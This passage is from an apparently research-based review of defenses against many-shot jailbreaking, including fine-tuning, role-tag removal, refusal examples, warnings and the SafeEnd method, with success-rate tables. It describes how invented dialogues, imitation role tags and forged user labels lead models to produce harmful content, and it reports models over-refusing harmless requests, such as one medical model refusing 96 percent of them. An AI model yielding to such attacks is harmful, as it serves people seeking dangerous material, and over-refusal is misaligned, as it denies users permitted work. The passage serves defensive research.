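The researchers also give a theoretical reason, an upper bound they proved on the error an attacker can cause in a simplified model of in-context learning. The bound depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the numbers of examples the attacker alters in testing and training. If the test attack becomes 100 times as long, the training attacks need to be only 10 times as long to keep this ratio constant. In the experiments, the ratio correlated strongly with the attacks' success rate when training and testing used the same search method. With other methods, the correlation was often weaker or absent, in some cases because the attacks almost never succeeded after training.

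There are good reasons to doubt that the same rule holds for shots. If it did, a developer who had trained a model on 10-shot attacks and found it safe against 30 shots could make it safe against 3,000 by training on 100. However, the proof assumes that the altered part of the prompt isn't much longer than the clean part, whereas a many-shot attack consists almost entirely of the attacker's examples. The 120-token suffixes were also shorter than a typical shot. Anil and colleagues tested this more directly and found that training on up to 10 shots left the slope about the same over 30 shots.

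Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning works against attacks longer than those used in training. Their longest training prompts for harmful questions had 49 shots, and they tested attacks of up to 48.

Models can also be safety-trained on other kinds of long prompts. *LongSafety* (2024) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and InternLM models on a long-context safety dataset and found that they then declined harmful requests that came with long inputs. It also measured whether the models kept their abilities on short and long tasks. Training on multi-turn conversations can also help against many-shot attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two such methods cut the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench requests from 63.5 percent to 28 and 25 percent.

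## Fine-tuning combined with removing role tags from the input

Anthropic's fine-tuning had raised the intercept without changing the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result on a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on longer attacks with more varied formatting, and they also tested having the model's host remove role tags from the user's message. Each defense on its own stopped nearly all the attacks that used harmful questions, but only fine-tuning stopped the attacks that made the model insult its users.

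### What removing the tags does

If an attacker can write real role tags, invented replies carry the same marker as replies the model wrote. A company that hosts a model can prevent this because its software assembles the final prompt. The software deletes any role tags inside the user's message, then puts genuine tags around the whole message.

Commercial services already do something like this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper on how models identify the speaker, gives Claude as an example. If a user types a role tag, the model may receive it as several ordinary tokens instead of the one special token that marks a role.

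The attacker can still write an invented dialogue, but has to label the speakers some other way. Ackerman and Panickssery assumed that attackers would do this, so in their tests of tag removal they replaced the real tags with imitation tags, such as the word "Assistant" in round brackets. A program chose new imitation tags at random for each prompt and used them consistently within it.

Tag removal works only if the host controls the software, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can skip that step.

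### The training set

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all of the model's layers in one pass over about 4,000 examples. They chose that number because the model stopped improving beyond it in pilot runs.

The researchers made two kinds of attack from invented dialogues. In one, the assistant answered harmful questions, with 8 to 49 shots. In the other, it insulted people who had asked harmless questions, with 8 to 65 shots. They made 24 attacks of each length for each kind, or 2,400 in total if they used every length in those ranges. Half of the attacks used real role tags, and the other half put the whole dialogue inside a single user message with imitation tags.

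Each attack ended with what the researchers call a recovery, in which the assistant refuses a harmful question or politely answers a harmless one. They computed the loss, the error that training reduces, only on this final reply, so the harmful replies were in the model's context but it was never trained to produce them.

In a side experiment, the researchers also computed the loss on some of the invented replies, hoping to help the model distinguish real assistants from invented ones. This flattened the slopes very effectively. The model's own replies still looked fine, but the researchers abandoned the method as too dangerous because it might be teaching the model to behave badly.

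The remaining training examples were meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Most were everyday and scientific conversations of up to 40 exchanges. A few were number puzzles in which the user's message gives examples of a sequence and the model has to continue the pattern. These were meant to keep the model from learning to ignore examples.

### Results at the maximum length

The researchers tested the model on new attacks of the two kinds it was trained on, and on harmful questions from two sources they hadn't used in training. Each test had 100 attacks of 48 shots, except the third set of harmful questions, which had 28. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of appropriate replies, averaged over the two judges.

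| Attack | No defense | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55 | 99 | 98 | 97.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5 | 100 | 96 | 99.5 |
| Insults | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

On harmful questions, tag removal did at least as well as fine-tuning, without any training. It mostly failed on insults. Claude rated 27 percent of the replies appropriate and GPT-4 rated 46 percent appropriate, so more than half of the attacks still worked by either count. With only 4 shots, about 55 percent of replies were appropriate when the tags were removed, compared with 58 percent when the attacker could use real tags.

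A likely reason is that the final question in an insult attack is harmless, such as a question about guitars. It gives the model no reason to refuse, so the model's tone depends much more on the examples, which have the same tone whether or not their role labels are real. A question about how to steal money, by contrast, gives the model a reason to refuse regardless of what came before it.

Fine-tuning alone already brought every score in the table to 96 percent or more, so those scores give little reason to combine the defenses. The case for combining them is that, at the maximum length, the combination gave a significantly higher NLL than fine-tuning alone on three of the four sets, though the gains were small.

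### Did fine-tuning change the slope?

Ackerman and Panickssery plotted the logarithm of the average NLL per token and fitted a straight line to it. Their published numbers are consistent with each other if each slope is the change per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means added shots make the harmful answer more likely, and a positive slope means they make it less likely. The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002.

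| Attack | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With no defense, the slope was steeper than in the first column on all three sets of harmful questions. On insults, both slopes were −0.013, so removing the tags did not slow the effect of added shots there.

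Fine-tuning changed the slope over the tested range. On three of the four sets, the harmful answer became no more likely as the attack grew, a result Anil and colleagues never achieved. The different scoring can't explain this, because averaging the NLL over tokens instead of summing it lowers the line but barely changes its slope. The fitted line also has no floor, K, but this matters little because a higher K would also count as lasting protection.

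The exception is the first set of harmful questions, where the slope stayed clearly negative even with both defenses. This is odd because the harmful questions used in training came from that set, yet the fine-tuned model did better on the two sets it had never seen. By the strict standard, the combined defense only delays attacks of this kind.

The other weakness is the short range, since a line that is flat up to 48 shots could start to fall at 500. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge this, but point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope in attacks of hundreds of shots on larger models. That is weak reassurance, because those models hadn't had this training and so can't show whether a slope flattened by training stays flat. Ackerman and Panickssery also suggest that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if it appeared.

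### Reworking the projection of 256 shots

The slope on the first set is still negative, so a long enough attack should eventually succeed. The projection is about 256 shots if the attack succeeds when the NLL per token falls to 1.0 (a logarithm of zero).

For the fine-tuned model, the logarithm was 0.03 at 48 shots and fell by 0.011 with each doubling of the number of shots. At that rate, it would reach zero after about 2.7 more doublings (0.03 / 0.011), at roughly 320 shots. Using the fitted intercept of 0.10 instead gives about 550. Both estimates are close enough to 256, given how much rounding affects the result when the slope is this shallow.

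The threshold is a bigger problem. The researchers inferred it from two results for the model before fine-tuning. With tags removed, the model gave almost no bad replies at 48 shots. With real tags, about 94 percent of its replies were appropriate at 4 shots, which the researchers took as the start of jailbreaking. But the same model scored about 94 percent with no shots, so the 4-shot attack apparently had no effect.

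With tags removed, the logarithm had fallen to −0.06 at 48 shots, below the supposed threshold, yet 99 percent of the replies were still appropriate. If the fine-tuned model also resisted the attack until the logarithm fell to −0.06, the attack would need about 14,000 shots, or about eight more doublings from 48. That is about 1.7 million tokens, at the 125 tokens per shot that the researchers' estimate implies.

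So the same data are consistent with anything from a few hundred shots to more than ten thousand, and the threshold may differ before and after fine-tuning. The sensitivity also helps attackers. If the threshold is 1.0, another technique that lowered the NLL by less than 10 percent would be enough to reach it at 48 shots.

The lower projections matter because they fall within the model's context window. The tests were limited to 8,192 tokens, but NVIDIA lists a maximum of 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, enough for about 1,000 of these shots.

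### Why the result differs from Anthropic's

Ackerman and Panickssery offer two explanations: they varied the role tags in training, and they used a weaker model.

Varying the tags could plausibly help. If every training attack has the same layout, a model can learn to react to the layout and miss the same behavior in another form. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, a study of models that accept pictures as well as text, attributes a similar weakness to safety training that uses only one arrangement of special tokens. Varied tags would force the model to rely on what the invented assistant does. However, this explains resistance to unfamiliar formats better than why the slope also flattened for attacks with real tags. To find out whether varying the tags helped, someone would have to fine-tune a second model on the same attacks with only real tags and compare the slopes.

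The training attacks were also much longer than Anthropic's, which is at least as good an explanation. Unlike Anthropic's model, this one never had to handle attacks longer than those it was trained on. More training can't be the reason, because 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens total at most 33 million tokens, and Anthropic's supervised run used about a billion.

The weaker model may also help explain the difference. Larger models had steeper slopes in Anil and colleagues' tests, so a small model may start with a slope that is easier to flatten. But a shallow slope hadn't made Llama safe, since it insulted the user in nearly every 48-shot test before fine-tuning. If model strength is the main reason for the difference, the defense would work less well on the large models that most people use, and an experiment on one 8-billion-parameter model can't rule that out.

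### Effects on ordinary use

Training a model to refuse attacks can make it refuse harmless requests too. To check for this, the researchers used 200 harmful requests from OR-Bench, a public test of refusals, and 200 harmless ones that sound harmful. The model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than it had before fine-tuning, and it refused the harmful ones at least as often.

The fine-tuned model still learned the number task as well as before. In this task, the model gets no instructions and has to work out a rule from up to 64 examples, each pairing a row of sixteen ones and zeros with a row of the words "evens" and "odds". The result is useful because the task has the same structure as an attack, with many examples followed by a request.

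The fine-tuned model showed signs of getting worse only in conversation. Its scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of multi-turn conversation, didn't drop. But when the judges compared the two models' replies side by side after a long, harmless conversation, they preferred the original model's. In two of the three published examples, the original model gave a detailed list and the fine-tuned one gave a short paragraph.

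Most of the fine-tuned model's replies were still appropriate when judged one at a time. The largest gap was on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Claude rated 88 percent of the replies there appropriate, down from 93 percent, and GPT-4 rated 69 percent appropriate, down from 78 percent. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the test was too small to exclude a loss of 10 points or more. It was also the only one of these tests in which the earlier messages were related to the last one, so it comes closest to how people use a chat assistant.

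Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the style changed because the training set had too few ordinary conversations, and that the change would fade if a developer mixed these attacks into full safety training. That seems reasonable, though they didn't test it.

### Can removing tags be enough?

Tag removal assumes that a model relies on the tags to tell who is speaking, but there is good evidence that models also infer this from the text itself.

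Anil and colleagues examined a model's activations when unrelated words replace the user and assistant tags. To find a direction in the activations that separates the two roles, they averaged the difference between the activations at user tags and at assistant tags over 1,000 conversations. They then replaced the tags in other conversations with arbitrary pairs of words, such as the names of two fruits. The activations at these words had little to do with the roles at first, but lined up with the correct ones within a few exchanges.

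The model learned which word marked the user and which marked the assistant even when a conversation opened with the assistant's message, unlike its training conversations. It initially confused the two words' roles, then corrected the mistake as it read further. A long attack can therefore teach the model what the attack's imitation tags mean, and having many shots makes this easy.

Ye and colleagues studied role perception more directly. They took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in turn in five kinds of role tag: system, user, assistant, tool (for outside material such as web pages) and the model's private reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify which tag surrounded the text. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could only learn how the tags affect the activations.

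Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent when they deleted every tag and 85 percent when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The model's internal response to text that sounded like its reasoning was nearly the same whatever the tags were, which they call "role confusion".

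The pattern held in four models and 200 real conversations. After the researchers wrapped users' messages in tool tags, the probe still gave a 76 to 88 percent probability that they were user text. Text that merely claims a role, as an imitation tag does, also affected the models' activations. When the researchers typed a label such as "User:" in front of a command hidden in a web page, the activations shifted towards those for genuine user text.

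Role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file by placing a command on a web page, the success rate was 2 percent for the commands that the probe scored as least like user text and 70 percent for those it scored as most like user text.

These experiments concerned hidden commands and forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues mention many-shot jailbreaking as another attack that imitates a trusted role, but they didn't test it, and they leave open whether other attacks work the same way. Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that real tags have some effect. Removing them raised the share of appropriate replies from 55 to 99 percent on the first set of questions, which would be unlikely if only style mattered. Still, the insult attacks succeeded without real tags, and in Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0, changed labels made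 such attacks stronger. Removing tags is easy and worth doing, but a developer shouldn't rely on it alone.

Fine-tuning may not teach a model to tell roles apart either. Ye and colleagues distinguish models that recognize where text comes from, and so ignore commands from the wrong source, from models that have memorized what known attacks look like and fail when an attack takes a new form. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) raised the same doubt about fine-tuning against prompt injection, which hides commands in outside text. According to Ye and colleagues, that paper found that models can learn shortcuts based on where text appears in the prompt.

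The slopes suggest that Ackerman and Panickssery's model may have at least partly memorized the pattern. A model that could distinguish the invented replies from its own should be unaffected by them, which would give a flat line. On the second set of harmful questions, the line rose, meaning that more shots made the harmful answer less likely. We would expect this if the model had learned to treat a long run of harmful exchanges as a warning sign, since a longer run is easier to recognize.

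A more robust defense would mark the source of every token in a way that an attacker can't type. Ackerman and Panickssery tried this during fine-tuning by adding one set of numbers to the activations for user text and another to those for assistant text. None of the versions reliably beat ordinary fine-tuning. They thought the model might not understand the marks, so they first trained it on exercises that depended on them, such as picking out the assistant's tokens from a random mixture. The model learned this perfectly, but the skill didn't carry over at all to refusing many-shot attacks.

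## Adding warnings or refusal examples to the prompt

A company that can't retrain a model can still add its own text around a user's message. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0. In-Context Defense, which places examples of refusals before the prompt, lowered the success rate of a long attack from 61 to 54 percent. Cautionary Warning Defense, which places a written warning before and after the prompt, lowered it from 61 to 2 percent. Both build on methods that other researchers published in 2023 for much shorter attacks.

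### Refusals as examples

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced In-Context Defense, which puts examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the user's message. The defense mirrors a small-scale form of many-shot jailbreaking that uses at most 20 examples. The researchers collected the refusals by giving harmful requests to Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, without any jailbreak.

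The tests used only one or two refusals and covered GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen. Most of the attacks contained no examples. Some added adversarial suffixes to the request. Another, PAIR, used a second model to reword the request until it worked. Two refusals cut the success rate on Vicuna of suffixes developed on other models from 60 to 4 percent. PAIR's success rate fell from 20 to 2 percent on GPT-4, but only from 59 to 48 percent on Vicuna.

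The researchers also tried the defense against their own attack on Vicuna, with these success rates:

| Refusals placed first | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

With ten harmful examples, the attack still worked more than half the time, and the second refusal added little to the first.

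Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a few refusals should be enough. They treat a model as a mixture of a harmful mode, with a small weight λ, and a safe mode, with weight 1 − λ. Each example is evidence about which mode is producing the text. A harmful answer multiplies the odds of the harmful mode by at least e^Δ, where Δ measures how easy it is to tell the two modes' answers apart. A refusal divides the odds by at least e^Δ. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the harmful mode's, it is enough to give k harmful examples, where

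k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

For refusals and the safe mode, the formula has 1 − λ in place of λ. Safety training makes λ tiny, so ln(1/λ) is large while ln(1/(1 − λ)) is almost zero. If λ is one in a million, Δ is 1 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 20 harmful examples but only 6 refusals.

However, the theorem only covers prompts with one kind of example. If a prompt contains both harmful examples and refusals, all with equal weight, the same assumptions imply that each refusal cancels one harmful example. In the invented case, the harmful mode becomes more likely once harmful examples outnumber refusals by 14. Adding 20 refusals would raise the number of harmful examples an attacker needs from 14 to 34. This fixed increase matters little to an attacker with room for hundreds of examples.

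### Reminders as instructions

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses instructions instead of examples. The idea comes from psychology, where people use reminders to stick to an intended behavior. The method adds text before the user's message instructing the model to answer responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, then adds a sentence after the message that repeats most of this.

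Xie and colleagues tested the self-reminder on 580 prompts, which combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with ten harmful tasks, such as producing fake news. All but one of the jailbreaks told the model to play a character who is free of the usual rules. The reminder cut the average success rate from 67 to 19 percent on ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), from 20 to 5 percent on GPT-4 and from 14 to 5 percent on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the rate fell only from 87 to 70 percent. They think this is because Vicuna's training did not emphasize human values, which left little for the reminder to invoke.

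They also tried each half of the reminder separately on ChatGPT. Neither half worked as well as both together, but the opening text worked better than the closing text.

Another of their experiments is closer to many-shot jailbreaking because it included an invented assistant reply. The researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses of people at Enron. With an ordinary jailbreak, they got an address 63 percent of the time, and the reminder cut this to 21 percent. Adding an invented reply in which ChatGPT agreed to the jailbreak raised the success rate to 93 percent, and the reminder only cut it to 80 percent. They suggest that the invented reply weakened the reminder. On Claude 2.0, a warning still had some effect against hundreds of invented replies, although this experiment might lead us to expect otherwise.

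### Anthropic's test on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues chose 256 harmful questions and attacked Claude 2.0 with 8 to 205 shots. For In-Context Defense, they recorded the model's refusals of 20 other harmful questions, checked them by hand and put the same 20 question-and-refusal pairs at the start of every prompt.

The Cautionary Warning Defense begins each prompt with a paragraph warning the model that the question it is about to receive might be an attempt to trick it into violating its core values. The paragraph asks the model to reflect before answering and says it is free to refuse, but also asks it to consider the intent carefully because the question might be harmless. After the user's question, a one-line reminder tells the model to reply only if doing so is compatible with its principles.

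Neither text mentions invented dialogues or long prompts, so the model has to judge the question without a rule for recognizing a many-shot attack.

| Defense | Order of the prompt | Success rate at 205 shots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Attack, question | 61% |
| In-Context Defense | 20 refusals, attack, question | 54% |
| Cautionary Warning Defense | Warning, attack, question, short reminder | 2% |

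The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. On 256 questions, 2 percent is about five harmful answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent, but that uncertainty is small compared with the drop from 61 percent. Chance might explain the 7-point drop from the refusal examples at a single length, but they lowered the success rate slightly at every length tested, so they probably had a small effect.

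The paper is inconsistent about which questions these were. The main text gives the three success rates as results for the deception category, while the appendix describes questions from all the categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because the 61 percent here is much closer to the average across the four categories in the paper's main experiment than to the rate for deception. In that experiment, with no defense and 205 shots, the attack's success rates against Claude 2.0 were 59 percent on average and 73 percent for deceptive requests.

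### Why the warning may have worked better

Wei and colleagues had found the opposite. In their tests, two refusals did at least as well as a self-reminder against every attack on every model, and often much better. On Vicuna, for example, the reminder cut the success rate of the transferred suffixes to 39 percent, while the refusals cut it to 4 percent. But those attacks contained no harmful examples to outnumber the refusals, and the researchers put the reminder only in the system message, not on both sides of the user's text.

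The small number of refusals relative to harmful examples could explain much of In-Context Defense's weakness. If each refusal cancelled one harmful example, 20 refusals would make a 205-shot attack about as strong as one with 185 shots. Judging by the attack's success rates against Claude 2.0 at 128 and 205 shots, that would lower the success rate by about 3 percentage points. The measured drop was 7 points, which is larger but still small. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that more refusals might help against longer attacks, but consider it impractical to adjust a defense to the size of each attack.

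In one toy model of in-context learning, an attention head averages over all the examples, and 20 refusals would make up only 9 percent of a set of 225. A warning isn't one of the examples, so it isn't diluted in the same way and could affect the answer through a different mechanism. Developers also train chat models extensively to follow instructions, which may be why a short instruction can have more influence than a long series of examples.

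The position of the added text may also explain the difference. The refusals came before the whole attack, nearly 70,000 tokens from the end of the longest prompts, while the short reminder came immediately before the model's answer. Chen and colleagues later found that the position of a refusal example matters a great deal on Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps Anthropic's closing line produced most of the effect and the opening paragraph was unnecessary. Or the defense may need both, as the self-reminder did on ChatGPT. But that earlier result comes from jailbreaks of a few hundred words, and the opening text may matter less when an attack is at least as long as a book chapter.

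The defenses also differed in content, since the warning mentioned a possible trick and asked the model to think about intent, while the refusals only showed how an assistant had answered other questions.

No experiment separated these explanations. Researchers could separate them by testing the opening paragraph alone, the closing line alone, and the same 20 refusals moved to the end of the prompt. If one sentence after the question proved to be enough, developers could leave out the rest.

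### What the drop to 2 percent leaves open

Anil and colleagues never compared warnings and fine-tuning on the same measure, so their results don't show that warnings work and fine-tuning doesn't. They judged targeted fine-tuning by the slope of the NLL up to 30 shots, and the warning only by the attack's success rate up to 205 shots. The attack might also have had a low success rate against the fine-tuned models at 205 shots, and the warning might have left the slope unchanged, as fine-tuning did.

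A warning that only raises the number of shots an attack needs could appear to prevent the attack. In the invented model from the worked example, doubling C raised that number from 64 to 256. If a warning had the same effect, a test that stopped at 205 shots would record almost no successes, although an attacker could succeed with 256. The real warning may have done better, but only NLL measurements or much longer attacks could show this.

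The test also covered only one model and one kind of behavior, answering questions that ask for harmful material. A warning to watch for harmful questions might fail against attacks that elicit insults in reply to innocent questions, just as tag removal mostly failed against them.

The largest gap is the effect on ordinary users. Anil and colleagues didn't test the warning on harmless prompts, and they left the trade-off between safety and usefulness to future work. The sentence about harmless questions was presumably meant to prevent over-refusal, but a model that refused everything would have scored better than the 2 percent they recorded.

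In Anthropic's announcement, Anil and colleagues attribute the drop from 61 to 2 percent to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". In the paper's matching experiment, they used no classifier and added the warning to every prompt, all of which were attacks. In the announcement, they also compare the technique to Anthropic's handling of election questions, where a system identifies relevant queries and adds context to them, so Anthropic may have planned to add the warning only to suspicious prompts.

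If so, the 2 percent is a best case for the whole system, because any attack the classifier missed would reach the model without a warning. For example, if it missed 10 percent of attacks and the success rates were otherwise the same, about 8 percent of all attacks would succeed. In return, most harmless prompts would reach the model unchanged.

### Later tests of refusal examples

Chen and colleagues tested In-Context Defense against many-shot attacks on newer models, with ten refusals in the prompt. It was again weak:

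| Model | Success rate with no defense | With In-Context Defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% |

The defense prevented between 5 and 14 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about 11 percent on Claude 2.0. The paper describes these attacks as 32 shots long, but it also reports that undefended Qwen2.5-7B had a success rate of 22 percent at 32 shots and reached 39.5 percent only at 256. It is therefore unclear how many harmful examples accompanied the ten refusals, at least for that model.

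The evidence on harmless tasks is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores on standard language tasks changed little, while its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, rose from 8.89 to 9.24 out of 10 when the prompt included two refusal examples. Chen and colleagues found that In-Context Defense lowered GPT-4o's scores by less than one percentage point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

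But *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) reports that the same kind of defense cut GPT-4o's score from 98 to 62 percent on GSM8K and from 90 to 35 percent on MMLU, an earlier version of MMLU-Pro. Differences this large probably come from the choice of refusals or their formatting. A model may learn from the examples to refuse requests in general, not just harmful ones. A developer using In-Context Defense would have to test the exact examples on ordinary work.

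### Later tests of reminders

Researchers still use the self-reminder. *Self-Guard* (2026) places nearly the same wording before and after the prompt as the first stage of a defense for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares a new defense with the original wording. Neither these studies nor the later tests below measure how well a warning works against many-shot attacks, so the evidence on that question still comes from Claude 2.0.

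Against other attacks, the reminder has had mixed results on newer models. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* reports that the reminder cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, from 84 to 68 percent. It helped most against an attack that disguises requests as code, cutting its success rate from 100 to 56 percent, but did not change the success rate of one that uses nested fictional scenes. The replies' average score on a second scale, where lower is safer, fell much further, from 4.42 to 1.64, so the success rate may understate how much the reminder helped.

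Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 language models plan the actions of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They then tested the self-reminder on the 17 models that had violated medical ethics in response to more than 80 percent of these instructions. It lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. This is a poor result because the instructions contained no jailbreak, but these were the least safe models in the study. The result fits the earlier finding on Vicuna that a reminder does little for a model without good safety training.

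Reminders seem to have little effect on harmless requests, on average. Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT on twelve language tasks, including summarization and translation, and found similar scores with and without the reminder. The largest drop, from 73 to 69 percent accuracy, was on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers attribute this drop to more cautious "neutral" answers. The reminder also made ChatGPT add remarks about being a responsible AI, which could annoy users. On GPT-4o, *Why Not Act on What You Know?* reports a loss of one percentage point on both GSM8K and MMLU.

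An average can hide a serious failure in one model. Nakao and Takemoto also gave their 17 models harmless versions of the robot instructions. Over-refusal rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, with no significant change overall. But MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, went from refusing 7 percent of the harmless instructions to 96 percent, which made it useless as a robot controller.

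These tests mostly used short, single, harmless requests. A warning about tricks is most likely to worsen the answers to harmless prompts that resemble a many-shot attack, such as the translator's 200 sample sentences followed by a request. A developer could easily test this by running a few hundred such prompts with and without the warning and comparing the answers.

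## Placing one refusal example after the question

In-Context Defense puts its refusals before the attack, where they have little effect. Chen and colleagues' method, SafeEnd, instead adds one fixed exchange after the user's question, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant apologizes and declines. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests from 63.5 to 4.2 percent. Their explanation, that examples in a prompt act like training, is much less convincing than the result.

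In the rhyming example, the model would receive the 200 couplets, the question about Peru, and then one more exchange in which a user asks for a rhyme and the assistant declines. SafeEnd uses the same exchange for every prompt, model and attack.

### Results on four models

The table gives success rates for plain many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
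| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 35.5% | – | – |
| In-Context Defense | 55.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Goal Prioritization | 52.0% | 31.5% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 25.0% | 14.5% | – | – |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

MTSA and MUSE fine-tune a model on multi-turn safety conversations. The perplexity filter looks for text to which the model assigns low probability, so it works better against attacks made of random-looking characters than against fluent dialogue. Goal Prioritization, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has the model write five candidate replies and then ranks them. The table has gaps because the fine-tuning methods need the model's weights and the filter needs its token probabilities.

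SafeEnd's advantage is largest on the two small models. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack rarely worked even without a defense, SafeEnd prevented a little over half of the successes.

Across the four models and two sets of requests, SafeEnd reduced the success rate of plain many-shot attacks from between 10 and 75 percent to between 3.5 and 4.5 percent. Chen and colleagues also tested it against Crescendo, which gradually leads a conversation from an innocent topic to a harmful one, and X-teaming, in which several attacking models work together over many turns. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both to 0.0 percent in all sixteen tests, including one where Crescendo had succeeded against GPT-4o every time without the defense. The paper gives no margins of error, and results this consistent need replication by another group.

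SafeEnd had little measured effect on ordinary ability or speed. On seven tests, including mathematics, science questions and work with long documents, no model lost more than 0.7 points. Llama's average score fell from 33.9 to 33.6 with SafeEnd, compared with 31.3 for MTSA and 32.1 for MUSE. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot prompt, while In-Context Defense added 0.3 seconds with its ten refusals and Goal Prioritization added 7.5 seconds. MTSA took 5.5 hours to train and MUSE took 4.2.

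Over-refusal barely changed either. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and OKTest of everyday questions that a model should answer.

| Model and test | No defense | SafeEnd | MUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

The only noticeable rise was on OKTest with Qwen, where the rate doubled from a very low level.

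### Longer attacks

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks of 32 to 256 shots. With SafeEnd, the success rate never rose above 4.2 percent on Llama, 3.5 percent on Qwen, 2.5 percent on DeepSeek-V3 or 2.1 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it didn't grow with the number of shots. This is encouraging because the refusal stays the same distance from the reply, however long the attack is.

These attacks were short by current standards, though. The paper lists average prompt lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens across models. If those prompts had 32 shots, 256 shots would take roughly 13,000 to 43,000 tokens. Even 43,000 tokens is well below the longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' tests and the context limits of many current models. Chen and colleagues also measured only success rates, so added shots may still have made harmful answers more likely without yet making them common.

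The shot counts are inconsistent as well. The paper says its main results come from 32-shot attacks, but in the length test, undefended Llama reached 63.5 percent at 64 shots and Qwen reached 39.5 percent only at 256. The main table therefore seems to give each model's highest rate rather than its rate at 32 shots. SafeEnd's rate was low at every length, so this doesn't undermine the main finding, but the size of the improvement at any one length is uncertain.

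### Where the refusal goes

The most informative experiment moved the same refusal to different places in the prompt. Chen and colleagues ran it on Llama, with these success rates:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
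| After the question | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the start, one refusal did almost as well as the ten in In-Context Defense, which left an attack success rate of 55.0 percent, only 3 points different. SafeEnd's advantage over that defense must therefore come mostly from position. Refusals at the front may even have had no effect, because the researchers describe these as 32-shot attacks too, and the undefended rate at 32 shots was presumably lower than the 63.5 percent that Llama reached at 64.

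This fits the idea that, when the Cautionary Warning Defense protected Claude 2.0, the short reminder after the question did most of the work.

### The attack as implicit fine-tuning

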